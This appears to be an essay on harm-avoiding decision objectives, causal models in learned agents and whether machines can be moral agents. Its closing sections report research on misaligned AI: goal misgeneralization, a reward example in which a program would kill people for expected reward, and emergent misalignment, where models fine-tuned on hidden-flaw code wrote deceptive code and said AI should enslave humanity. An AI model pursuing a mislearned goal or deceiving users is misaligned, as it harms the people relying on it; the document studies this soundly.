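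Richens and colleagues propose that a decision-maker subtract a penalty for expected harm from the expected benefit. If survival is worth 1 and λ is the weight on harm, drug A scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours drug A. The researchers also applied the idea to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, where harm meant doing worse than on no drug. A somewhat lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

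Penalising harm is different from being cautious about risk. In another example, Alice has a risky investment and an AI assistant that can multiply it by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel it. An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss. One that penalises variation never chooses the extra $10, since the trade leaves her risk unchanged, and it may cancel the investment instead. It treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm either takes the $10 or increases the investment, depending on λ, and never lowers her expected return.

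An engineer could get the same result by adjusting an ordinary objective, but the adjustment can fail if the drugs change. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if its score depends only on the circumstances, the act and what actually happens. A factual objective could favour drug A by giving an extra penalty for each death on drug B. Suppose the manufacturer then changes both formulas, so that drug A saves 80% and kills 20%, while drug B cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. The survival rates stay the same, so the objective gives the same scores and the system keeps choosing drug A, which now kills people who would have lived.

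Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that there is a default action and at least two others, and that the person affected cares enough about the outcome that, for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better for her than the worst outcome of the other. This excludes only unusual patients, such as someone who would rather die treated than survive untreated. They also assume that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. An action does needless harm if another action would have been at least as good for her on average and less harmful. Under these assumptions, for every factual objective there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which a policy that is best by that objective does needless harm. Retraining the system on the same objective after the change doesn't help.

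The theorem doesn't imply that such changes are common, and an engineer who notices one can write a new objective. The harm penalty avoids the problem only if the system has a correct causal model of the new situation, which the trial data may not provide. Still, the result counts against the hope that a system trained only on approval and disapproval of results could learn to avoid harm in every new setting.

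### Objections to counting what didn't happen

Many statisticians reject this approach. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn call similar proposals for medicine "dangerously misguided" because they make treatment depend on outcomes nobody can observe. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud point out in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that if the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will generally let more people die.

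Suppose a new version of drug B saves 85% of patients and kills 15%, including 7.5% who would otherwise have lived. With λ = 1, it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, which is below drug A's 0.8, although five more patients in every hundred will die on drug A. A patient who chooses for himself doesn't know which group he belongs to, so he has every reason to take the new drug. This is a strong objection to a large penalty on harm, but not to the theorem, which concerns only harm that brings no compensating benefit. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, also argue that in uncontroversial settings people who use counterfactuals and people who don't will make equivalent decisions.

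Another objection is that comparisons of harm can form a cycle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three treatments for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Possible results |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

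If a patient's results under different treatments are independent, strong antibiotics give a better result than no treatment with probability 7/12, weak antibiotics give a better result than strong ones with probability 7/12, and no treatment gives a better result than weak antibiotics with probability 25/36. A doctor who always switches to the treatment more likely to help than to harm will therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. The average rank is 3.5 for all three treatments, so a doctor who compared averages would rate them equally. The cycle arises partly because this way of counting harm ignores its size, treating a drop from 4 to 3 the same as a drop from 4 to 1.

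Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raised a similar worry with Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. If being saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as being saved by choosing the other, the theory recommends the more dangerous gun. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same probabilities and weights make sense in other cases. Suppose a judge can release a defendant or demand bail, and bail prevents a new arrest in 1/7 of cases (about 14%) and causes one in 5/42 (about 12%). The judge may reasonably care more about the people who are arrested because of bail than about those who avoid arrest because of it.

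Koch and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as long as one ranks whole situations, including what would have happened under each alternative. The preferences seem incoherent when one ranks only the results that occur. Brown's satisficing theory failed his dominance condition for much the same reason. So a person who cares about counterfactuals needn't be confused. Whether she should care about them in a given case is a separate question, and she shouldn't when someone is holding a gun to her head.

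The practical objection is harder to answer. Koch and colleagues report that trial data can establish the expected value of a counterfactual preference only if that value depends solely on how often each outcome occurs under each treatment. Such preferences can distinguish drug A from drug B only by favouring one of them by name.

### A forest that burns either way

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) describes an early attempt to train a system to avoid causing harm. In its example, a camper called Albert is in a dry forest. Lighting a fire at a safe site earns a reward of 10. An unsafe site is easier to reach and earns 20, but a fire there will burn down the forest, which has a reward of −100. A pyromaniac in the forest will eventually burn it down anyway.

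The total is therefore −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, so an ordinary learning program learns to always burn down the forest. Subtracting points for the fire can't help, because the fire happens either way.

Herlau gave his program a causal diagram. When the forest burns, a definition of causation like the one applied to Alice's theft identifies the causes, which may include both the camper and the pyromaniac. The program then estimates how much its own actions hastened each cause and counts only a corresponding share of the −100 against itself. After training, its estimated blame was 0.989 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Camping unsafely was worth about 20 − 98.9 = −78.9, and camping safely about 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The program learned to camp safely, although it scored lower by the original rewards.

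The example is very small, and it depends on a diagram that Herlau supplied. The program learned what it could influence, but it did not learn what counts as a cause. The part that identifies causes belongs to the training and, like Alcaraz's judge, adjusts the reward from outside. Herlau calls his notion of blame rudimentary and does not claim that morality is only a matter of avoiding it. But the experiment shows that a machine can treat burning down a forest itself differently from the forest burning down for other reasons. A reward based only on the state of the forest could not have taught it that difference.

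### Causal models in learned agents

Herlau's diagram came from an engineer. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that under certain conditions a system must learn such a diagram for itself. Suppose a program reads a barometer to decide whether its owner should take an umbrella. Low air pressure causes both rain and a low reading, so the program can do well just by following the needle. If someone jams the needle, the program will go wrong unless its choices reflect the fact that the needle doesn't cause the rain.

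Richens and Everitt consider a program that adapts as well as possible to every change of this kind, given information about what has changed. They show that an observer who saw its choices under all the changes could reconstruct which variables affect which, and how strongly. If its choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. The theorem assumes that no single choice is best whatever happens, and that the program's decision doesn't affect the variables that matter, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Later work, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to decisions that do have such effects.

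Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They showed that an observer can discover what an agent that pursues many-step goals has learned by offering it choices between goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals for the next ten attempts: the door opening at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. A capable agent will choose "more than 6" over "at most 6", but "at most 7" over "more than 7". From the point where the agent switches, the observer can tell roughly how often it expects the door to open. The better the agent is and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate its model of the world has to be. Nothing similar follows for an agent that looks only one step ahead. Researchers call results of this type selection theorems, a term also used in the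 subtitle of *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026).

These theorems apply only to agents that succeed across an enormous range of changes or goals, and we need separate evidence to show that any existing system does. They also establish only that the information is present in the agent's choices. Similarly, a person who rides a bicycle well has in some sense learned a good deal of mechanics, but she may be unable to use it to answer a question.

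The models in these theorems are also not enough for counterfactual reasoning. Suppose you bet on heads and lose. You can ask how likely you are to win by betting on tails next time, and the answer is one half. You can also ask whether you would have won this time by betting on tails, and the answer is yes, because your loss shows that the coin landed tails. The theorems guarantee a model for answering questions like the first. The second also requires working backwards from what happened to facts you couldn't see. An agent might know exactly how many patients live on drug A, on drug B and on nothing, and still not know whether drug B killed the man in front of it.

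Experiments in 2025 showed both gaps in practice. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very well. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, but its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and different samples suggested different laws. It had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits. This is compatible with the theorems, since a system can predict familiar orbits without being able to cope with every change.

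Yuefei Chen and colleagues gave language models 1,000 counterfactual questions about invented causal systems, with nonsense names so that the models couldn't rely on familiar facts. Most models scored close to chance. Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues tested working backwards more directly, using short computer programs with a hidden value that the model had to infer from the output. Accuracy was 25 to 40% lower than on questions that only required predicting the effect of a change, even for strong models of the time such as OpenAI's o4-mini.

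Much stronger models have since replaced those systems, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but a finding about training may last longer. When Vashishtha's team trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of stronger ones, the smaller models improved on similar programs but got worse on counterfactual math problems. Models trained by reinforcement learning to get the answers right improved on both. So learning from results can apparently teach a system to reason about what would have happened. But by Richens, Beard and Thompson's theorem, a score based only on results can't reliably make the system use that ability to avoid harm.

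## Whether a moral agent needs a mind

Herlau's camping program learned not to burn down the forest, but nobody supposes that it cared about the forest. A person in its place would have had a plan, reasons and perhaps a conscience. Philosophers disagree about which of these a moral agent needs, and on the minimal view it needs none of them. They also disagree about whether anything could have a plan or a reason without being conscious.

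### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality". They begin with levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features an observer chooses to take into account. A buyer may describe a car by its price and previous owners, while a mechanic may describe it by its engine and bodywork. They think nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a level. At that level, an agent must have three properties.

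- Interactivity: it and its surroundings act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that Donald Michie designed in 1961 to learn noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes the move it stands for. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it used. After a draw, the operator puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more. Eventually Menace stops losing. Whether it is an agent depends on what the observer can see.

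| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game | yes | yes | no |
| A series of games | yes | yes | yes |
| A series of games and the contents of the boxes | yes | yes | no |

One game is too short to show any learning. Over a series of games, Menace seems to change its rule for choosing moves. But someone who looks inside the boxes sees that the rule is always to draw a bead at random, and only the number of beads changes. Menace therefore counts as an agent only in the middle row.

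Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can do something that causes moral good or evil. They imagine two agents that look after hospital patients. Both take in information, make decisions without prompting and revise their methods based on results. One kills a patient and the other cures her. One is a human being and the other is a program, but we can't tell which is which from this description. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if the human being is a moral agent at this level of description, so is the program.

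They judge whether an agent is good or evil by calculating some quantity from what the observer can see and setting a limit for it. For an email filter, the quantity might be the share of messages it misplaces. If the limit is 1%, a filter that misplaces 8 messages in 1,000 is morally good, and one that misplaces 15 is evil. People have to choose the limit by their own moral judgment, so they can't learn what goodness is from the calculation.

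Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, which makes it easier to accept calling an email filter evil, something most people would hesitate to do. An agent is accountable for good or evil if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the mental states that make praise or blame appropriate. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying hard to avoid both, so he was accountable but not responsible. A rescue dog that finds someone under the snow is playing a game as far as it knows, but it is still the source of something good. Floridi and Sanders count the dog as a moral agent, and they agree that scolding software would be ridiculous.

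### Too many agents

Critics complain that this definition counts far too many things as moral agents. A hospital thermostat that learned from the patients' condition would be a moral agent, although an ordinary thermostat would not, because it never changes its own rules. A bacterium that adapts to its surroundings and kills its host would apparently qualify too. Floridi and Sanders accept this larger class of agents as a consequence of their approach.

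Making agency depend on the observer causes a less obvious problem. A customer who can't read a program's code may see an agent where its programmer sees only fixed rules, so a company could apparently turn its product into a moral agent by keeping the code secret. Floridi and Sanders can answer that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues against them that, at the designer's level, a program running on a table of rules it can't modify is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. The designer's level does seem more suitable than the customer's for deciding who is responsible for harm.

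Another objection is that the definition replaces the traditional question, which was who can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, points out that tornadoes also operate without human help, and that this doesn't make them agents of any kind. Floridi and Sanders can exclude tornadoes because they don't learn from experience. But it is hard to see why learning would turn a cause of harm into a wrongdoer, and identifying the learning systems that cause harm doesn't answer the traditional question. Brey suggests calling anything with moral implications in a network of people and things a "moral factor", without attributing moral agency to it. A speed bump outside a school is a moral factor in this sense.

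Defenders of the minimal view reply that we need to assess harmful behaviour whoever or whatever produces it. This is often urgent with software, because large teams write it using components from elsewhere and other people alter it after its release, so the harm may not be any individual's fault. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi later considered networks of people, programs and mixed teams that together do harm although no single member does anything wrong. He proposed holding every contributing member responsible by default, whatever its intentions.

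This is a good reason to study what machines do, but a weaker reason to call them moral agents. An engineer can trace a bridge's collapse to a faulty bolt and replace it without calling the bolt an agent. The minimal view is more convincing when it separates what an agent does from whether it deserves blame. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) similarly separates agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them, but she doesn't give up the traditional question. She thinks that the language models and reinforcement-learning systems of the time were neither, because they had no mental states and so couldn't act intentionally.

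### The demand for consciousness

Deborah Johnson, a leading defender of the traditional view, also requires mental states. According to *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020), she holds that an agent's own beliefs and desires must give it a reason to act and directly cause what it does. Many philosophers go further and hold that only a conscious being could meet such conditions.

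The dispute is about whether moral agents need phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as what it is like to burn your hand. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, which requires only that information be available for reasoning and memory. Semler agrees that moral agents need access consciousness.

Himma, in *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, starts from two abilities that most philosophers require of moral agents. One is free choice. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry doesn't freely choose what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in obvious cases. People and dogs can both act, but Himma thinks only people can deliberate about reasons.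 He finds it reasonable to suppose that free choice and knowledge of right and wrong both require consciousness.

It is unclear why applying moral rules or deliberating should require consciousness. To see that the rule against killing applies to firing a loaded gun at someone's head, a person must recognise the situation and draw an inference, and feeling doesn't obviously help with either. We are usually aware of deliberating, but people sometimes go to bed undecided and wake up knowing what to do, so some deliberation may be unconscious. Himma also argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel pride and shame. This is a more serious objection to the idea that a machine could be a moral agent.

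Véliz compares algorithms to zombies. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Moral zombies would give to charity, protect the vulnerable and betray their friends as people do, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such creatures, but thinks it incoherent to imagine them as moral agents. In her view, algorithms are already like limited moral zombies, because they do some things that people do, such as selecting job candidates, but feel nothing.

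Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with weights. On her view, a being that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. If a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it, Véliz thinks the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it is only following an instruction and has no desire to relieve the ache or any idea how it feels.

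Véliz therefore rejects James Moor's well-known classification, which separates machines that can identify moral problems and work out solutions from full moral agents, which are also conscious and have free will. She thinks the two categories are the same, because nothing could respond adequately to moral problems without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

Véliz also says that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This describes language models poorly, since GPT-4 changed its advice about the aspirin when the user said that an ambulance was coming, although that doesn't show that it treated the ambulance as a reason. The point doesn't apply to zombies, since a good argument would change a zombie's mind whenever it would change a person's. If zombies are not moral agents, this can't be because of anything they fail to do. Véliz's argument therefore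 rests on her claim that moral understanding requires some experience of pain and pleasure.

### What a robot could do without feeling

Semler denies that moral agency requires consciousness. She imagines that a team of engineers and philosophers is trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, but can't make it conscious. She then argues that the robot could have each of the abilities a moral agent needs.

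The robot must first be able to act. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these mental states needn't involve any feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and takes her passport to Zurich because of it, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing for one.

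These examples don't fully answer philosophers such as John Searle, who argued that a state counts as a belief only if its owner could in principle become conscious of it. Kaitlyn can bring Switzerland to mind whenever she likes, which the robot could never do. Semler's better argument is that none of the main theories of belief mentions experience. They explain belief by what it represents, by its causes and effects, or by how it helps make sense of behaviour.

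The robot must also have moral concepts, such as wrongness. Raffaele Rodogno compares wrongness with red. A blind woman with a device that detects the colour of whatever she touches could make most of the inferences that sighted people make about red things. But he thinks she would miss some of what "red" means, because colours affect people's moods through how they look, and that someone who never felt guilt or indignation would similarly miss some of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind woman still has the concept of red, and can learn that blue calms people, and even why. We can think about other people's pain without experiencing it directly. Similarly, a robot could know that people want pain to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad.

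Responding to moral reasons takes three further abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower one and hurt nobody. He must notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the quick path, and be able to change his plans because of it. The robot could learn about the danger from a description. Véliz objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of such reasons. Semler accepts that people often do, but she points out that fear and self-interest also move people, often the wrong way. If we learned that a woman had made many careful moral decisions without any feelings about them, we wouldn't conclude that she had ignored the reasons.

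Finally, a moral agent needs to understand why acts are right or wrong. Semler follows Hills in treating moral understanding as a set of abilities, none of which obviously requires feeling. Semler adds that moral understanding always goes beyond a person's own experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but many people understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer.

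Some philosophers think that moral understanding also requires empathy. Elisa Aaltola observes that psychopaths can often work out what other people feel but don't share the feeling, and concludes that moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler answers that psychopaths also have trouble governing their own lives rationally, which might explain their behaviour just as well. Or they might be moral agents who behave badly.

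Véliz's claim about understanding is the weakest step in the argument. Everyone in her examples has felt something. She says only that we need some experience of pleasure and pain to extrapolate from, not that we must have experienced every kind of suffering. Semler concedes her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. People born unable to feel physical pain are perhaps the nearest real case. We blame them if they deliberately break someone's arm, but they have felt grief and embarrassment, so Véliz can allow that they understand what they have done.

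If asked why pain is bad, the robot can answer that people want pain to stop and that pain keeps them from sleeping and working. But if pain is bad mainly because of how it feels, this answer leaves out the main reason. The robot would have to take that reason on trust, as Eleanor took her friend's word that eating meat was wrong. It might know that torture is wrong, and draw many correct conclusions from this, without fully understanding why torture is wrong.

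This difficulty may not apply to all of morality. The second shopkeeper refuses to overcharge a child because it would be unfair, and she may not need to have felt pain to understand this reason. Véliz could reply that unfairness matters only because its victims can be happy or miserable, but many Kantians would deny this. So whether a being without feelings could understand morality depends partly on what morality is ultimately about.

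### Motivation and the meaning of moral agency

Even if the robot understood what was right, it might have no motive to do it. Véliz thinks that imagining the pleasure or pain we might cause moves us to act well. Semler objects that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the view that people act only for their own benefit. In the best-known version of egoism, that benefit is pleasure. But a person moved by sympathy has a feeling without aiming at her own pleasure, so Véliz can reject egoism too.

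Semler's other reply is more convincing. If the robot can have desires, it can want other people's lives to go well, and that desire can guide what it does. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it gets no pleasure from satisfying them.

A critic may still feel that Semler hasn't described a real moral agent. She replies that the critic must explain why only conscious actions count, without implying that people lack moral agency whenever they act without thinking. She also accepts that her argument won't convince philosophers who put emotion at the centre of responsibility. Her conclusion could be read as saying that the robot would be a moral agent, or that people who insist on consciousness must say which ability requires it and why. Her argument supports the second better, because it leaves the doubt about understanding open.

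### Companies

Most people think companies can act, but few think a company has feelings of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can be an agent with judgments that differ from those of its members. Suppose a bakery will recall its bread only if the flour was contaminated, the contamination is dangerous and customers still have the bread at home. Its three directors disagree about which of these conditions are met.

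| | Contaminated? | Dangerous? | Still in homes? | Recall the bread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second director | yes | no | yes | no |
| Third director | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the directors vote on each factual question and follow the results, the company will recall the bread, even though none of them thinks it should. If they vote directly on the recall, the company will contradict its answers to the factual questions. List and Pettit conclude that a group can't always form consistent judgments by adopting the majority's opinion on every question. They think a group can be responsible if it faces a moral choice, can judge the options and controls what it does. List has also argued, tentatively, that groups lack phenomenal consciousness, partly because a company integrates information much less closely than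 a brain does.

If List and Pettit are right, the company seems to be a counterexample to Véliz's view, because it acts for reasons without feeling anything. Critics can reply, as Semler notes, that a company's members are conscious. Each of the three claims behind the recall had the support of two conscious people. So the example suggests that an agent need not itself be conscious, but not that an agent could exist without consciousness in any of its parts.

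Replacing the directors one by one with programs that voted the same way would remove the members' consciousness without changing the company's decisions. But whether the company would still be a moral agent is the same question Semler asked about her robot, so the example can't settle it. Semler doesn't base her argument on groups, and she leaves open whether companies are moral agents.

### Blame without suffering

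Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century English judge and politician, reputedly complained that companies have neither bodies to punish nor souls to condemn. Robert Sparrow made a similar point about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can't punish a machine because it can't suffer.

Whether this matters depends on what blame and punishment are for. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, a machine that feels nothing can't get what it deserves. If the aim is to prevent further harm, suffering is unnecessary. A fine can change what a company does because its managers and owners want to keep the money. Floridi and Sanders suggest that we could monitor and modify a harmful program, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without a backup. They compare these measures with what antivirus software does to an infected file.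 Nobody thinks the file is to blame, so even if the measures worked well, that wouldn't show that the program was responsible.

People who blame someone usually want that person to admit the wrong, explain it and put it right. Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows it did wrong, can explain why and offers compensation. She thinks it could be responsible even though it can't share its victim's pain. Praising it to make it happy would be pointless, but it could still deserve praise. Being at fault doesn't seem to depend on feeling the blame, since we blame dead people for what they did and shameless people who don't care what anyone thinks of them. Himma could answer that the dead could once feel shame, and that even shameless people can feel something.

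Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that companies can have a counterpart of guilt, because a company can recognise that it broke its own standards and change how it works. A sophisticated robot might do the same. But a company can pay for the damage out of its own funds, whereas a robot's owner would have to pay unless the law allowed the robot to hold property.

Behdadi and Munthe suggest that we stop arguing about what a moral agent is and instead ask how far to include machines in practices such as holding people responsible. The answer may vary from one practice to another. In her thesis, Semler argues that an artificial agent without consciousness couldn't play certain roles in the moral community, even if it were fully responsible for what it did. For example, a court might accept an explanation and money from an agent that had killed a man, but the agent couldn't feel sorry, even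 if his widow wanted it to.

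## What training on results teaches, and what training on reasons adds

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but loves sweets. An adult gives the child sweets for playing and more for winning. While she plays only for the sweets, she has no reason not to cheat if she can get away with it. But she may gradually discover things only chess gives her, such as the satisfaction of carrying out a plan against a good defence. She then has a reason to play fairly, since winning by cheating would give her none of these.

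MacIntyre calls chess a practice. A practice is, roughly, a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, in which people find goods they can't get any other way. Farming is a practice, but planting turnips isn't. Sweets, money and fame are goods external to a practice, because there are always other ways to get them.

If ethics is like this, a person could start out doing right for a reward and come to do it because it is right. Engineers also train machines with rewards, so it matters how this change happens and whether it could happen in a machine.

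### Making things and acting well

Aristotle distinguished making (*poiesis*) from acting (*praxis*). The goal of making is a separate product, such as a house, while the goal of acting well is the good action itself. We can therefore judge a house without knowing anything about its builder, but to judge whether someone acted justly, we need to know how she came to act as she did.

He also noticed that deliberate mistakes count differently in the two cases. A teacher who misspells a word on purpose is a better speller than a pupil who misspells it by accident. But someone who cheats a customer on purpose is less just than someone who miscounts the change.

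Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. This seems circular, since doing just acts seems to require already being just. He answered that people can do just acts without being just, as a pupil can write a grammatical sentence by luck or because somebody dictates it. A child who shares her toys because her father tells her to does a just act. But like the gangster who pays for his coffee, she doesn't yet act justly, because she doesn't choose the act for its own sake.

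Aristotle says less about how the child gets from one to the other. In an influential reading from 1980, Myles Burnyeat suggests that she first learns which acts are good and comes to enjoy them, and only later learns why they are good. Enjoyment matters to Aristotle because it is evidence of character. He thinks people who resist temptation have the virtue if they do it gladly, but not if they resent it. Kant, by contrast, gives more credit to someone who helps without taking pleasure in it.

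On this account, repetition alone isn't enough. Kant's shopkeeper may charge fair prices for forty years without becoming honest, because he has only practised charging whatever is profitable.

### Whether ordinary learning is enough

The philosopher Peter Railton argues that ordinary learning can produce a good deal of moral sensitivity. Animals learn what to expect, compare it with what happens, and correct their expectations. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, its brain activity traces the possible paths ahead, as if the rat were trying them out. Railton thinks human feelings belong to a similar system, which models what may happen and how good or bad it would be. A person whose feelings have been shaped by wide experience can respond to what matters in a situation before she can say what it is.

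Huckleberry Finn fits this account well. His reluctance to hand Jim over was based on better evidence than his belief that he ought to, because the reluctance came from weeks of living with Jim on the raft and the belief came from people who had never asked what Jim was like.

Railton extends the idea to artificial systems, arguing that a machine with general learning abilities might become sensitive to features such as harm and trust, and respond to them appropriately, without being a full moral agent. The difficult step is from predicting a harm to counting it as a reason, since a con man can predict very accurately what will hurt his victims without treating that as a reason to stop. Railton can say that people usually take this step because they simulate what others feel and evaluate it much as they evaluate their own prospects, but a machine would need some substitute for this process.

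Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, deny that any machine has taken it. They class what machines do as making, not acting. A cash machine pays out the right amount because engineers designed it to, and Sison and Redín think calling it honest would be as odd as calling a kettle ethical for boiling water. A millionaire politician may give to the poor out of kindness or for publicity. In their view, no similar distinction applies to a machine that can't depart from its algorithm, since it can work out the means to a goal but can't choose the goal.

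They add that moral reasoning differs from chess, where the goal of winning is external to the player and covers only one area of life, whereas a good person is good as a whole. MacIntyre would say that they have described chess as it looks to a child who plays for sweets and doesn't yet value the game itself.

Two of their arguments are weaker than they seem. The claim that machines work in only one domain is true of a chess program, but not of a language model that discusses medicine, contracts and family quarrels. And in a system that learns, the algorithm mostly specifies how training changes the system. It doesn't specify what the finished system will aim at, so those aims can surprise the people who wrote the algorithm. Neither objection undermines their point about internal goods, since engineers still judge such a system by what it produces.

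### Good results and the wrong aim

In 2022 two groups of researchers described a failure they called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for an aim other than the one its rewards were meant to teach. The program that ran past the coin in CoinRun was one of the first examples. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also trained a program to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for the chests. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. The program had learned to treat keys as a goal in themselves, and when the researchers supplied more keys than chests, it went on collecting keys it had no use for.

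Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained another program to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that already knew the order. The program did very well. Then the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the program followed it, losing points as it went. During training, following the partner had earned the same score as visiting the spheres in the right order.

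These experiments rewarded the right thing every time, but a system pursuing a different aim could have earned the same rewards. More varied training would rule out some of the wrong aims, though nobody can vary everything. Parents face a similar problem, because a child who shares whenever her father is watching may have learned to share or to please him.

A program that aims at exactly what its reward specifies may not be much better. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example called Cake or Death, from a 2016 paper by David Abel and others. A program must choose between baking people a cake and killing three people, without being told which is ethical. Baking is worth 1 if it is the ethical act, killing is worth 3 if it is, and a wrong choice is worth nothing. The program can also ask someone first. If the two possibilities are equally likely, baking at once is worth 0.5 on average, killing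 at once is worth 1.5, and asking first is worth 2. So the program asks, but if it couldn't, it would do best to kill. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the policy of asking is moral only incidentally, because the program chooses it for the expected reward.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can also learn a much broader lesson than its examples contain. They took several finished models and trained them further, a process called fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, and a Nature Asia press release says the effect appeared in several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

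GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before it was trained to, and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards, according to Nature Asia. The model also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. When asked for philosophical reflections, for example, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the figure was 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance.

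As a control, Betley and colleagues trained other copies of the model on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a security class. These copies largely avoided the broader change, as did copies trained on secure code. So the model's bad character, if that is the right word, depended on both the code and its apparent purpose.

This looks like a laboratory version of the two shopkeepers, who act identically for different purposes. The control doesn't completely separate purpose from outcome, though, because changing the request also changes what happens to the user. A hidden flaw harms a programmer who wanted a working program, while a teacher who asked for a flaw gets what she wanted. But the model received no results during this training. It learned from the text of requests and answers, which contained the difference between deceiving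 someone and helping a teacher.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) later reported that training on bad advice in fields other than code also produced the effect. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than comically wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor. The difference was small, but it fits the idea that the models were picking up on deceit, since a subtle error is better suited to deceiving someone. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists harmful financial and sports advice among other triggers and notes that the effect varies with the model, the subject and the format of the answer.

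The control result is less secure than the main one. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model, with 400 answers to the standard questions from each trained copy. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for copies trained on the educational version, so if anything, the stated purpose made misaligned answers more common. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training, but by the same measure, a step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did. One small model can't overturn results from larger ones, but it suggests that sensitivity to purpose may depend on the model.

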